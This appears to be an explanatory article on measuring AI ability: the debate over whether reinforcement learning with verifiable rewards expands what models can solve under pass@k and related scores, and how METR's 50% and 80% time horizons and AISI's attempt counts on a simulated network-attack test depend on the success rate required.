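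With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better than the base models. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems from the team behind Google's model of the same name, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

The effect grew with more training. In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection:

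| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Single-attempt accuracy nearly tripled, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts fell by 5 percentage points, or about 43 problems.

However, the base model did not always lead when Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms. On the same 821 problems, three of the six trained models had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model. On MATH500, an easier set, all six did. The differences were at most 1.2 points, so it is more accurate to call the trained models about equal to the base model than narrower.

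They also listed which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

Yue and colleagues also calculated the base model's probability of producing the trained model's solutions. For two AIME questions, these solutions were about as probable as the base model's own more typical answers. The team concluded that RLVR helps a model find correct solutions more efficiently but adds no fundamentally new reasoning, and that the base model limits what the trained model can solve.

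Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model, gave a different result. The model can pick up methods it would never have produced itself. A distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a clearly higher pass@k than its base model at every k. This is a useful control because it shows that comparing models at large k can detect new abilities when training adds them.

The sampling settings may have slightly lowered the trained models' results. The software drew each token only from the most probable candidates that together made up 95% of the probability. RLVR tends to concentrate probability on fewer tokens, and when one token has a probability of 96%, this rule excludes all the others. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of the trained models until their output was as varied as the base model's. The trained models improved slightly but still fell behind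 the base model, so reduced variety explains only part of the result.

### What a blind guesser would score

The conclusion that the base model sets the limit assumes that pass@k at large k marks the limit of what a model can do. Yue and colleagues don't claim that pass@k measures practical usefulness. They defend the assumption on the grounds that an average over a few attempts can miss problems a model would solve with more attempts. But a correct final answer shows little about a model's reasoning if the model could have guessed it.

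AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing is right 1 time in 1,000 on average and has a pass@1,024 of 64% (1 − 0.999^1,024). On questions with four options, random guessing has a pass@16 of 99%.

This hypothetical guesser would solve about 19 of the 30 AIME questions with 1,024 attempts at each, as many as Yue's trained 7-billion-parameter model and four fewer than its base model. Both models solved some questions far more often than once in 1,000 attempts, so they were not simply guessing. But the base model probably solves the four extra questions very rarely, and such rare successes are weak evidence of ability.

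Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and removed questions that a model might guess. They asked the base model to answer each question many times without reasoning, then discarded every question it got right occasionally but less than 5% of the time. This removed 12 of the 30 AIME questions. The base model still caught up on the remaining 18.

The researchers also read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On GSM8K, the base model had a success rate above zero but below 5% on 25 problems, and it gave at least one correct answer with valid reasoning on 24 of them. The filtered AIME had seven such questions. One was ambiguous, and five of the other six had at least one valid solution. For the trained model, the figures were 23 of 25 on GSM8K and four of six on AIME.

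Guessing also almost never works in programming, because a random program won't pass a set of unit tests. Yue's programming results nevertheless followed the same pattern as the math results. Weak tests can still accept wrong programs, as happened with Codex and AlphaCode, but those programs are usually close to correct. The guessing objection therefore weakens the AIME results much more than the general finding.

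### Requiring correct reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed CoT-Pass@K, a stricter score than pass@k. An attempt succeeds only if both its final answer and its chain of thought, the written reasoning, are correct. The score uses the usual pass@k estimator but replaces the number of correct answers with the number of attempts that meet both conditions.

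In two of their examples, the base model answered an AIME question correctly despite faulty reasoning. On a question about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola, it wrongly assumed that the rhombus must be a square and put one of its points in the wrong place, but still arrived at the correct answer, 480. On a question about a tetrahedron, it set up a calculation with several wrong entries, never carried it out, and gave the correct answer, 104. It seems more likely that the model remembered this answer from its training data than that it guessed correctly, since the exam took place before the model's release.

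Wen and colleagues compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR, using up to 1,024 attempts per question. This produced too much reasoning to check by hand, so they had an 8-billion-parameter language model check each solution three times. They calculated the score three ways, accepting a solution if it passed at least one, most or all of the checks.

When only the answer had to be correct, the result matched that of Yue and colleagues: the base model caught up with the trained model and sometimes overtook it. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead at every K up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was wider on the 2025 exam, which neither model could have seen in training. On two easier benchmarks the trained model's advantage was less clear, because the base model already solved most problems within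 a few attempts. On Minerva the trained model showed no improvement, perhaps because its training contained only math questions with whole-number answers.

The result depends on the judge. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand on the hardest questions, but they acknowledge that it sometimes accepts flawed reasoning and rejects sound reasoning. Because the same model checks the same text three times, it may repeat the same mistake. They also instructed the judge to count missing steps as errors. RLVR often makes solutions longer, so this rule could favour the trained model even where the base model's shorter reasoning is sound.

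Wen and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation of how a reward for correct answers can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the correct answer with probability α, and flawed reasoning does so with a lower probability β. If a share c of the model's attempts contain sound reasoning, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then GRPO's average adjustment in a large group is

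- for sound reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β)/σ
- for flawed reasoning: −c(α − β)/σ

With α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and c = 0.2, these are about +1.46 and −0.36. Sound reasoning therefore becomes more common even though the software doesn't check it.

This explanation is compatible with Yue and colleagues' claim because it describes reasoning that the model already produces some of the time. If c is zero, training has nothing to reinforce. The evidence against their view is the gap that remained at 1,024 attempts, but it shows only that the base model reasons correctly about some questions too rarely for 1,024 attempts to reveal it.

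### Requiring a minimum share of correct attempts

In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) deal with guessing without using a judge. Their score, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a proportion τ of its attempts. Agents A and B from the first section both had a pass@1 of 50%, but agent A's Cover@τ is 100% for any τ up to 0.5 and zero above that, while agent B's is 50% for every τ above zero.

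Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of these scores. If G(τ) is the value of Cover@τ, then

- pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1

When k = 1, every success-rate threshold τ has the same weight, so pass@1 is the average success rate across problems. As k grows, the weight moves towards τ = 0. At k = 1,024, more than 99% of it is on thresholds below 0.5%. As k increases without limit, pass@k approaches the share of problems with a success rate above zero.

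One of their test sets, of probability questions, has only 30 different correct answers. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved every question at least once in 8,192 attempts, but guessing at random among those 30 answers would solve about 99% of the questions with only 128 attempts at each. On a harder version of the same test, the base model led the trained models at thresholds below 1%, but its score had dropped sharply by the 2.5% threshold.

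The table gives averages over five kinds of math problem from OMEGA, a benchmark whose test questions differ systematically from the training questions. GRPO, GSPO, PPO and KL-Cov are training algorithms.

| Model | pass@1 | Solved in at least 20% of attempts | Solved in at least 80% of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| GSPO | 18.0% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
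| PPO | 18.4% | 22.7% | 13.7% |
| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

The base model almost never solved a problem reliably. The ranking of the trained models also depends on the threshold. PPO has a slightly higher pass@1 than GSPO, but there are fewer problems that it solves in at least 80% of attempts.

These figures don't refute Yue and colleagues, who agree that RLVR makes success more frequent. If the success rate on a problem rises from 5% to 90%, the problem counts as newly solved at both thresholds in the table, although the base model could already solve it in one attempt out of 20. Thresholds of 20% and 80% are much higher than needed just to exclude guessing.

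On the AIME, a much lower threshold than those in the table would rule out most lucky guesses. If a model had to answer a question correctly at least five times in 1,024 attempts, blind guessing would score about 0.4%, down from 64% under pass@1,024, while a model with a true success rate of 1% would still pass about 97% of the time. That rule would test Yue's claim more directly than either pass@1,024 or the thresholds in the table.

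### Longer training and the use of tools

Other replies, two of which Wen and colleagues summarise, argue that earlier experiments trained models too briefly or on too narrow a range of tasks. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues on prolonged reinforcement learning, reports that new reasoning patterns emerged. It suggests that earlier experiments may have stayed within one subject and stopped before real exploration began, but acknowledges some loss of capacity as measured by pass@k. *AceReason-Nemotron*, also from 2025, reports statistically significant gains in pass@k for k up to 1,024, with a lasting lead on a programming benchmark. Extra training steps alone probably don't explain these results, since pass@256 fell steadily over 450 steps in Yue's experiment on math.

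Yue and colleagues suggested that models might learn more if they could interact with an environment over many steps. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with an agent that could search a small collection of paragraphs. Their metric, PASS@(k,T), is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, with at most T rounds of searching per attempt.

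The second limit matters because some questions need searches that build on each other. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must first find out who the director is. An agent that can search only once per attempt can't look up both facts, however many attempts it makes.

Zhai and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained one copy with GRPO on 200 questions. A second copy learned to imitate expert solutions to the same questions. They then gave each model 64 attempts at 100 new questions of each type, with up to five rounds of searching:

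| Questions solved at least once | Original model | GRPO | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, no searching | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 73 |

On the last type, the usual pattern was reversed. With one attempt, the original model scored 36.3% and the GRPO model 33.5%. The GRPO model moved ahead at around four attempts, and its lead was largest at 64. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do.

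The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The lead of four questions comes from five that only the GRPO model solved and one that only the original model solved. If training made no difference and either model was equally likely to be the one that solved each of these six questions, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On the math questions, where the training had no overall effect, each model solved three that the other missed. The two types of search question together give a split of ten to two, which is stronger evidence, but it comes from one small model and one training run. Failing 64 times also doesn't prove that the original model could never solve a question.

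The comparison with imitation is more convincing. On questions with dependent searches, the GRPO model solved nine that the imitation model missed and missed only one that the imitation model solved. Imitating expert solutions made this model worse at the hardest type of question, which complicates Yue's finding that distillation expands a model's abilities.

Even Zhai and colleagues describe the training as shifting probability towards strategies that the original model already used, rather than teaching the agent new ones. Most of the change was in how the agent reasoned about the paragraphs it found. Yue and colleagues describe RLVR in nearly the same way but conclude that it adds no ability.

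Another tool gave a different result. In *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) let models write and run code while working on AIME questions. This raised pass@k compared with reasoning in text alone, but models without reinforcement learning still matched or overtook those trained with it as k grew.

In a separate test without the tool, Deng and colleagues gave three related models 640 attempts at each of 60 AIME questions. In every pair of models, each solved at least one question that the other didn't. Both imitation and reinforcement learning made some questions solvable and others unsolvable within 640 attempts. In Yue's AIME results, the base model had solved every question that the trained model could, but this pattern doesn't hold for every pair of models.

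### The dispute in 2026

Researchers on both sides agree that RLVR raises pass@1 and that, on standard math benchmarks, the base model often catches up as k grows. They disagree about which rare successes should count and whether other training methods would change the result. All the experiments described here used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the findings apply to much larger commercial models.

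In much of the newer work, researchers accept Yue's limit and try to overcome it. Le, Hua and Chawla start from an existing method that adds the first half of a worked solution to each training question as a hint, so that even hard questions produce some successes. Models trained this way came to depend on the hint, and without it the pass@8 of two small Qwen3 models on their own training questions fell by 27 and 11 points. Le, Hua and Chawla's method instead trains an adjustment to the model's internal activity that imitates the hint's effect, and it raised average pass@8 by 2.60% and 2.21%.

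Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, instead rephrase each training question in several ways, because a model may solve one version and fail another. They report gains of 4.97% and 4.35% in average pass@32 for the same two models, and consider 32 attempts enough to measure how widely a model explores. But in Yue's experiments some base models overtook their RL-trained versions only after hundreds of attempts, so gains at k = 8 or k = 32 can't settle the dispute. Researchers still disagree, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue in its title.

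### What counts as an ability

Part of the disagreement is about the word "ability", which philosophers have long discussed. Anthony Kenny describes a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once. He can't repeat the shot, so in Kenny's view he doesn't have the ability to hit the bull. J. L. Austin describes a golfer who misses a very short putt that he could have holed. He still has the ability, because even skilled people sometimes fail for no particular reason.

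Pass@k can overstate ability, and pass^k can understate it. A darts player who hits the bull on average once in 1,000 throws has a pass@1,000 of 63%, while a golfer who holes 99% of his short putts has a pass^100 of only 37%.

Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin have applied this philosophical work to machine learning. They propose, roughly, that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. The "if it tried" condition matters because a model can fail without really attempting the task. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no worked examples, and the responses were often badly formatted or nonsensical, so some of the gain from training may come from teaching the model to answer the question at all. The 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on MATH500 rose from 34.5% to 74.4% in the first 150 steps and by only two points in the next 300, which fits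 this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Suppose a model genuinely attempts a problem and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. By Kenny's standard it lacks the ability, since it can't repeat its success when asked. Austin's example doesn't support crediting it with the ability, because his golfer usually succeeds, whereas this model almost always fails. It also isn't reliable in Harding and Sharadin's sense. On all three views, training that raises its success rate to 90% gives it an ability it didn't have before, even if the base model already had some chance of producing every correct solution.

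Yue and colleagues would describe the same change as better sampling of an existing ability. The wording doesn't affect what the model can do after training, but whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable still matters for planning. Zhai and colleagues point out that if it mainly improves reliability, the base model limits what the trained model can do, and developers should put more effort into pre-training and better data.

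A model that writes a valid 20-step proof in 1 of every 1,000 attempts must have some relevant skill, although it can't produce one reliably. Random text will practically never form such a proof, so this success rate is far above chance. On the AIME, the same rate would not be evidence of skill, because blind guessing achieves it.

A verifier can make up for the model's lack of reliability. If a proof checker tests 5,000 independent attempts by this model, at least one will be valid 99.3% of the time. The combined system would then reliably succeed when it tried, so it has the capability on Harding and Sharadin's definition. The model alone still doesn't, because each attempt is as likely to fail as before.

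One way to test how much the verifier contributes to a model's successes is to replace the model with a blind guesser. With 5,000 attempts per question and the answer key as its verifier, a guesser would solve 99.3% of AIME questions, so the same score from a model under these conditions would show nothing about the model. With a proof checker as the verifier, the guesser would find almost no proofs, so a model's successes would be mostly its own.

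## METR's time horizons: success half the time or four times in five

METR, a research organisation, publishes one of the best-known charts of AI progress. It plots models by release date and time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a fixed success rate. METR usually sets that rate at 50% but also publishes a series at 80%. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%.

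### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the longer tasks, which appears in Gary Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph*, is to write software that matches incoming payments across time zones and currencies without processing any of them twice.

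METR first times skilled professionals on the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times they took when they succeeded. For the payment software, this was 23 hours 37 minutes. For some tasks, METR has no reliable times and uses estimates instead.

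Each model then attempts every task several times. METR now uses six runs per task, while Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight for the original tests. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes the predicted success rate on a task of length t as

- S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

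where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%, which is h × 4^(−1/β). If β is 1, the model succeeds 50% of the time at h, 80% at a quarter of h and 20% at four times h. A smaller β gives a flatter curve and puts the 80% horizon further below h.

A time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an AI works on it. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, because someone who already knew the project would need less time.

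Each horizon is the task length at which a model's average single-attempt success rate falls to 50% or 80%, so the underlying curve is in effect pass@1 plotted against task length. The six runs of each task make the estimate more precise and aren't scored as pass@6 or pass^6. Because the rate is averaged across tasks, a model can have an 80% horizon of about an hour without solving every one-hour task four times in five. It could always solve 80% of them and never solve the rest.

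### Why METR chose 50%

METR chose 50% because it is the easiest level to estimate robustly. A 99% horizon would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. It would also be much more sensitive to broken tasks. If one task in 50 were impossible to pass, no agent could average more than 98%, so none would have a 99% horizon, while the 50% horizon would hardly change.

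### The gap between the two horizons

The table shows METR's estimates for seven models. The figures for GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview come from the larger set of tasks that METR has used since January 2026, and the others from the original set. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) collects the values for o3 and GPT-5.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
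|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 min | 37 s | 15% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 25% |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at most 19% |

The longest horizons are very uncertain. *The Autonomous Frontier* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its analysis and lowered its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to about 12 hours. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval around this estimate still ran from 5 to 66 hours.

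To measure a model's ability, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it solves, and the best models now solve some of the hardest ones. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of those 31. In May it added a warning to the chart that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits its own trend lines to both series and, as METR does, leaves out models above that limit.

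METR responded in November 2026 with an update that used longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. One new task required models to design AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

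### A constant chance of failure

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of why agents do worse on longer tasks. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and an agent fails the whole task if it fails any one of them. If the chance of failure is the same for every minute of human working time, the success rate on a task of length t is

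- p = 2^(−t/T)

where T is the 50% horizon. T then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes a task of length T half the time completes one of length 2T a quarter of the time. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to produce two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

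In this model, an agent succeeds with probability p on tasks of length T × ln(p)/ln(0.5), where T is its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32T, the 90% horizon about a seventh of T and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord converted these ratios into delays using the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found. The 80% horizon would reach a given length about one year after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about four years after it. If horizons double every four months instead, the delay for the 99% horizon is about two years.

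### Counting rules in months of progress

The same formula shows how much the choice between pass@k and pass^k matters. With four attempts at each task, the model gives these lengths:

- Pass@4 is 50% when all four attempts fail half the time. This means (1 − p)^4 = 0.5, so p is 0.159 and t is 2.65T.
- Pass^4 is 50% when all four attempts succeed half the time. This means p^4 = 0.5, so p is 0.841 and t is 0.25T.

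An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would have a horizon of 5 hours 18 minutes if one success in four attempts were enough, and 30 minutes if all four attempts had to succeed.

The pass@4 horizon is about 10.6 times the pass^4 horizon, or 3.4 doublings. It therefore reaches a given length about 14 months earlier if horizons double every four months, and 24 months earlier if they double every seven. Two people who agree about how every model performs could therefore disagree by one or two years about when AI reached some task length.

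### Testing the model on the 80% horizon

These figures depend on Ord's assumption that the failure rate is constant. If it were, every 80% horizon would be 32% of the corresponding 50% horizon, but the ratios in the table are all lower, from 7% to 25%.

The ratios are not very stable, however. *The Ineliminable Anchor* reports that in March 2026 METR revised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons on the original tasks to about 55 minutes at 50% success and 20 minutes at 80%. This raises the model's ratio from 25% to 36%, slightly above Ord's prediction. That month METR corrected a mistake in regularization, a technique that usually flattens a fitted curve. A curve that is too flat puts the 80% horizon too low, so the mistake may account for some of the gap in the older figures.

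Zhao's fits to METR's original data also give higher ratios than the table for two models, with slopes that imply 27% for o3 and 29% for GPT-5. The ratio is still below 25% for the other three leading models in that dataset. Ord's model therefore seems to overestimate the 80% horizon, but only slightly for some models.

One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, a possibility Ord raised in a footnote. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and eight hours on the other half. Its failure rate is constant throughout each task, but its average success rate is 50% on 91-minute tasks and 80% on 20-minute tasks, which almost exactly matches o3's horizons.

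### What the repeated runs show

Differences in difficulty among tasks of similar length also bring pass@4 and pass^4 closer together. METR examined GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its 50% horizon. The model always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved each of the mixed tasks half the time, its pass@4 would be 65% and its pass^4 35%. If it instead solved every task half the time, the scores would be 94% and 6%.

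Other AI systems show this pattern too. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 METR tasks. Zhao reports their finding that all of a system's runs at a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% predicted if runs were independent.

If an agent's failure rate is constant over time, four attempts at a 15-minute task all succeed exactly as often as one attempt at a 60-minute task. This holds for any half-life, so the pass^4 horizon should be a quarter of the 50% horizon even across tasks with different half-lives. Alfredo Merlet Echavarría tested this on METR's records of individual runs. In results that Zhao cites, the single-attempt horizon was on average only 2.33 times as long as the pass^4 horizon on the original tasks and 2.39 times as long on the newer ones.

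A mixture of constant failure rates can't produce that result. Zhao gives two possible explanations. Agents may become more likely to fail as a task goes on, for example because earlier errors cause later ones. Or a task's difficulty for an AI may grow faster than the time it takes a person. METR's data can't show which is right, because agents never attempt the same task at different lengths.

Zhao's own model allows for unequal tasks and a failure rate that changes during a task, so applying it to Merlet Echavarría's measurement gives a better estimate of the gap between the counting rules. With an average ratio of about 2.36, the model puts the pass@4 horizon at roughly twice the single-attempt horizon. The pass@4 and pass^4 horizons then differ by a factor of about 4.7, or 2.2 doublings. That is about 9 months of progress at the faster rate and 16 at the slower one, compared with 14 and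 24 under Ord's assumption.

The true gap could be wider than this if runs that METR launched together were not independent. Zhao compared runs from the same batch with runs from different batches and found no clear sign of dependence, but the test could easily have missed a moderate amount.

### Other curves

Later researchers have fitted METR's results with a Weibull curve, a standard way to describe how long things last before they fail. It adds a shape parameter, κ, to Ord's formula. The failure rate is constant when κ is 1 and falls during a task when κ is below 1. According to Zhao, Fergus Hamilton found a κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models and about 0.37 for people. The values for AI models imply that a model's 80% horizon is 15% to 28% of its 50% horizon, which is closer to most of METR's estimates than Ord's 32%.

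In February 2026, Ord abandoned his hypothesis and concluded that agents' failure rates decline as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the curve doesn't support this conclusion either. For example, the agent with half-lives of 30 minutes and eight hours has a constant failure rate throughout each task. But on tasks of several hours, nearly all of its successes come from the easier kind, so its average success rate falls more slowly from there on, as it would if the agent had become less likely to fail.

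The same difficulty applies to people. Ord noticed that they succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks but more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would give about 6%. This may be because people recover from mistakes better than AI agents do, but averaging over people of different ability would produce a similar curve.

The shape of the curve is also not enough to convert counting rules into months, because the conversion depends on how often a model's attempts at the same task agree. If every task of a given length were equally hard, Hamilton's values of κ would imply a pass@4 horizon 14 to 51 times as long as the pass^4 horizon, compared with 4.7 times in the estimate that uses repeated runs.

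A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. They found that difficulty for AI barely changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, then rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

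The 80% horizon is particularly sensitive to how researchers treat tasks of the same length that differ in difficulty. Zhao describes work by Jonas Moss that separates success on a typical task of a given length from average success over all tasks of that length. Switching between these two measures changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

### Have both horizons grown at the same rate?

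In METR's first results, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213, a negligible difference given the margin of error of about 40 days. The ratio between the two horizons depends only on the curve's slope, β, so if the slope stays the same from one model to the next, both horizons grow at the same rate.

The two series moved apart in 2025. Between o3 in April and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, the 50% horizon more than tripled, while the 80% horizon rose by about a third, from 20 to 27 minutes. The apparent speed of progress therefore depended heavily on the success rate required.

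The difference largely disappears over a longer period. Between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon doubled about 8.2 times and the 50% horizon at least 7.9 times. The 50% horizon may have grown faster, because 16 hours is only a lower bound for Mythos Preview, but the results are also consistent with equal growth over three years. The divergence in 2025 could be partly noise, since the intervals for individual models are wide.

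Growth rates are also more robust than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Taking people's failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3.

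### The dispute over the 50% threshold

When METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, some commentators worried that the model had "broken" the chart by solving nearly every task in the test. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this was true only at an "arbitrary" 50% success level, and that requiring 80% or 95% on the same tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement. He considers reliability the key problem with generative AI and thinks a chart based on 50% success doesn't address it at all. A year earlier, he and Ernest Davis had objected to both the 50% mark and the use of human time to measure difficulty.

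METR's main reply is that the trend looks much the same at either threshold, and it expects a similar trend at higher ones. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* is otherwise very critical of the benchmark but agrees that the rate of improvement is similar at 80%, though over much shorter tasks. Comparing models at any fixed threshold is a reasonable way to measure how fast AI is improving.

This reply doesn't answer Marcus's objection about reliability. A company that needs an agent to succeed at least 80% of the time should plan around Claude Mythos Preview's 3-hour time horizon, not its 16-hour one, however fast both are growing. Marcus is also right that nobody has comparable data at 95% or 99%. METR extrapolates its expectation for those levels from its results at 50% and 80%.

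His point about remaining room also weakens METR's original reason for preferring 50%. The strongest models' 50% horizon is now in a range where METR has few tasks with measured human times. Their 80% horizon is only a few hours, so it may now be easier to measure.

But a higher threshold would not fully measure reliability in Marcus's sense. Like agents A and B in the first section, two agents can have the same average success rate at every task length, and therefore the same 80% horizon, but very different pass^4 scores. METR could distinguish them by publishing pass^4 curves from the runs it already has.

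The choice of tasks can matter as much as the threshold. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often OpenAI's agents completed real research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. So even in October, the agents succeeded less than half the time on tasks far shorter than 16 hours.

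In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues from data of this kind that METR-based forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. He reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. OpenAI's success rates are compatible with that, because the odds of success rose more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. On METR's kind of curve, this means the slope became flatter, so the 80% horizon grew more slowly than the 50% horizon. But two groups of tasks are too few to establish such a trend, and the averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models.

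## A simulated cyberattack and open Erdős problems: one success is enough

METR's time horizons depend on how often a model succeeds, but for some claims a single success is enough. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company network, although it failed in seven of its ten attempts. A few months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled several open mathematical problems, some only after failed attempts. Success is easy to recognise in both cases, because the attacker either takes over the network or doesn't, and a proof checker either accepts a proof or rejects it. Earlier failures don't undo a later success, since a proof is equally valid whether the model finds it on the first attempt or the fourth.

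### Three completions in ten attempts

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for dangerous abilities, often before their release. One test, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI reports that Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never finished and averaged 16 steps.

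"First model to finish" is a pass@10 claim, because one completion in ten attempts would have been enough to justify it. A model that finishes only 5% of its attempts has a 40% chance of finishing at least once in ten. Mythos Preview's ten attempts give an estimated pass@10 of 100%, a pass@1 of 30% and a pass^10 of zero.

Which model finishes first also depends on how many attempts the others had. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. Four older models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex, each had five attempts of that length. A model that finishes 30% of the time would still fail all five attempts 17% of the time, so one of the older models might have finished with more attempts. But this is less likely because none of them averaged more steps than Opus 4.6.

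### How much ten attempts can show

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with a result. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, it runs from about 7% to 65%. Three or more successes would be rare if the true rate were 7%, and three or fewer would be equally rare if it were 65%.

In May, AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. (The Decoder had earlier reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, a difference that is tiny compared with the uncertainty.)

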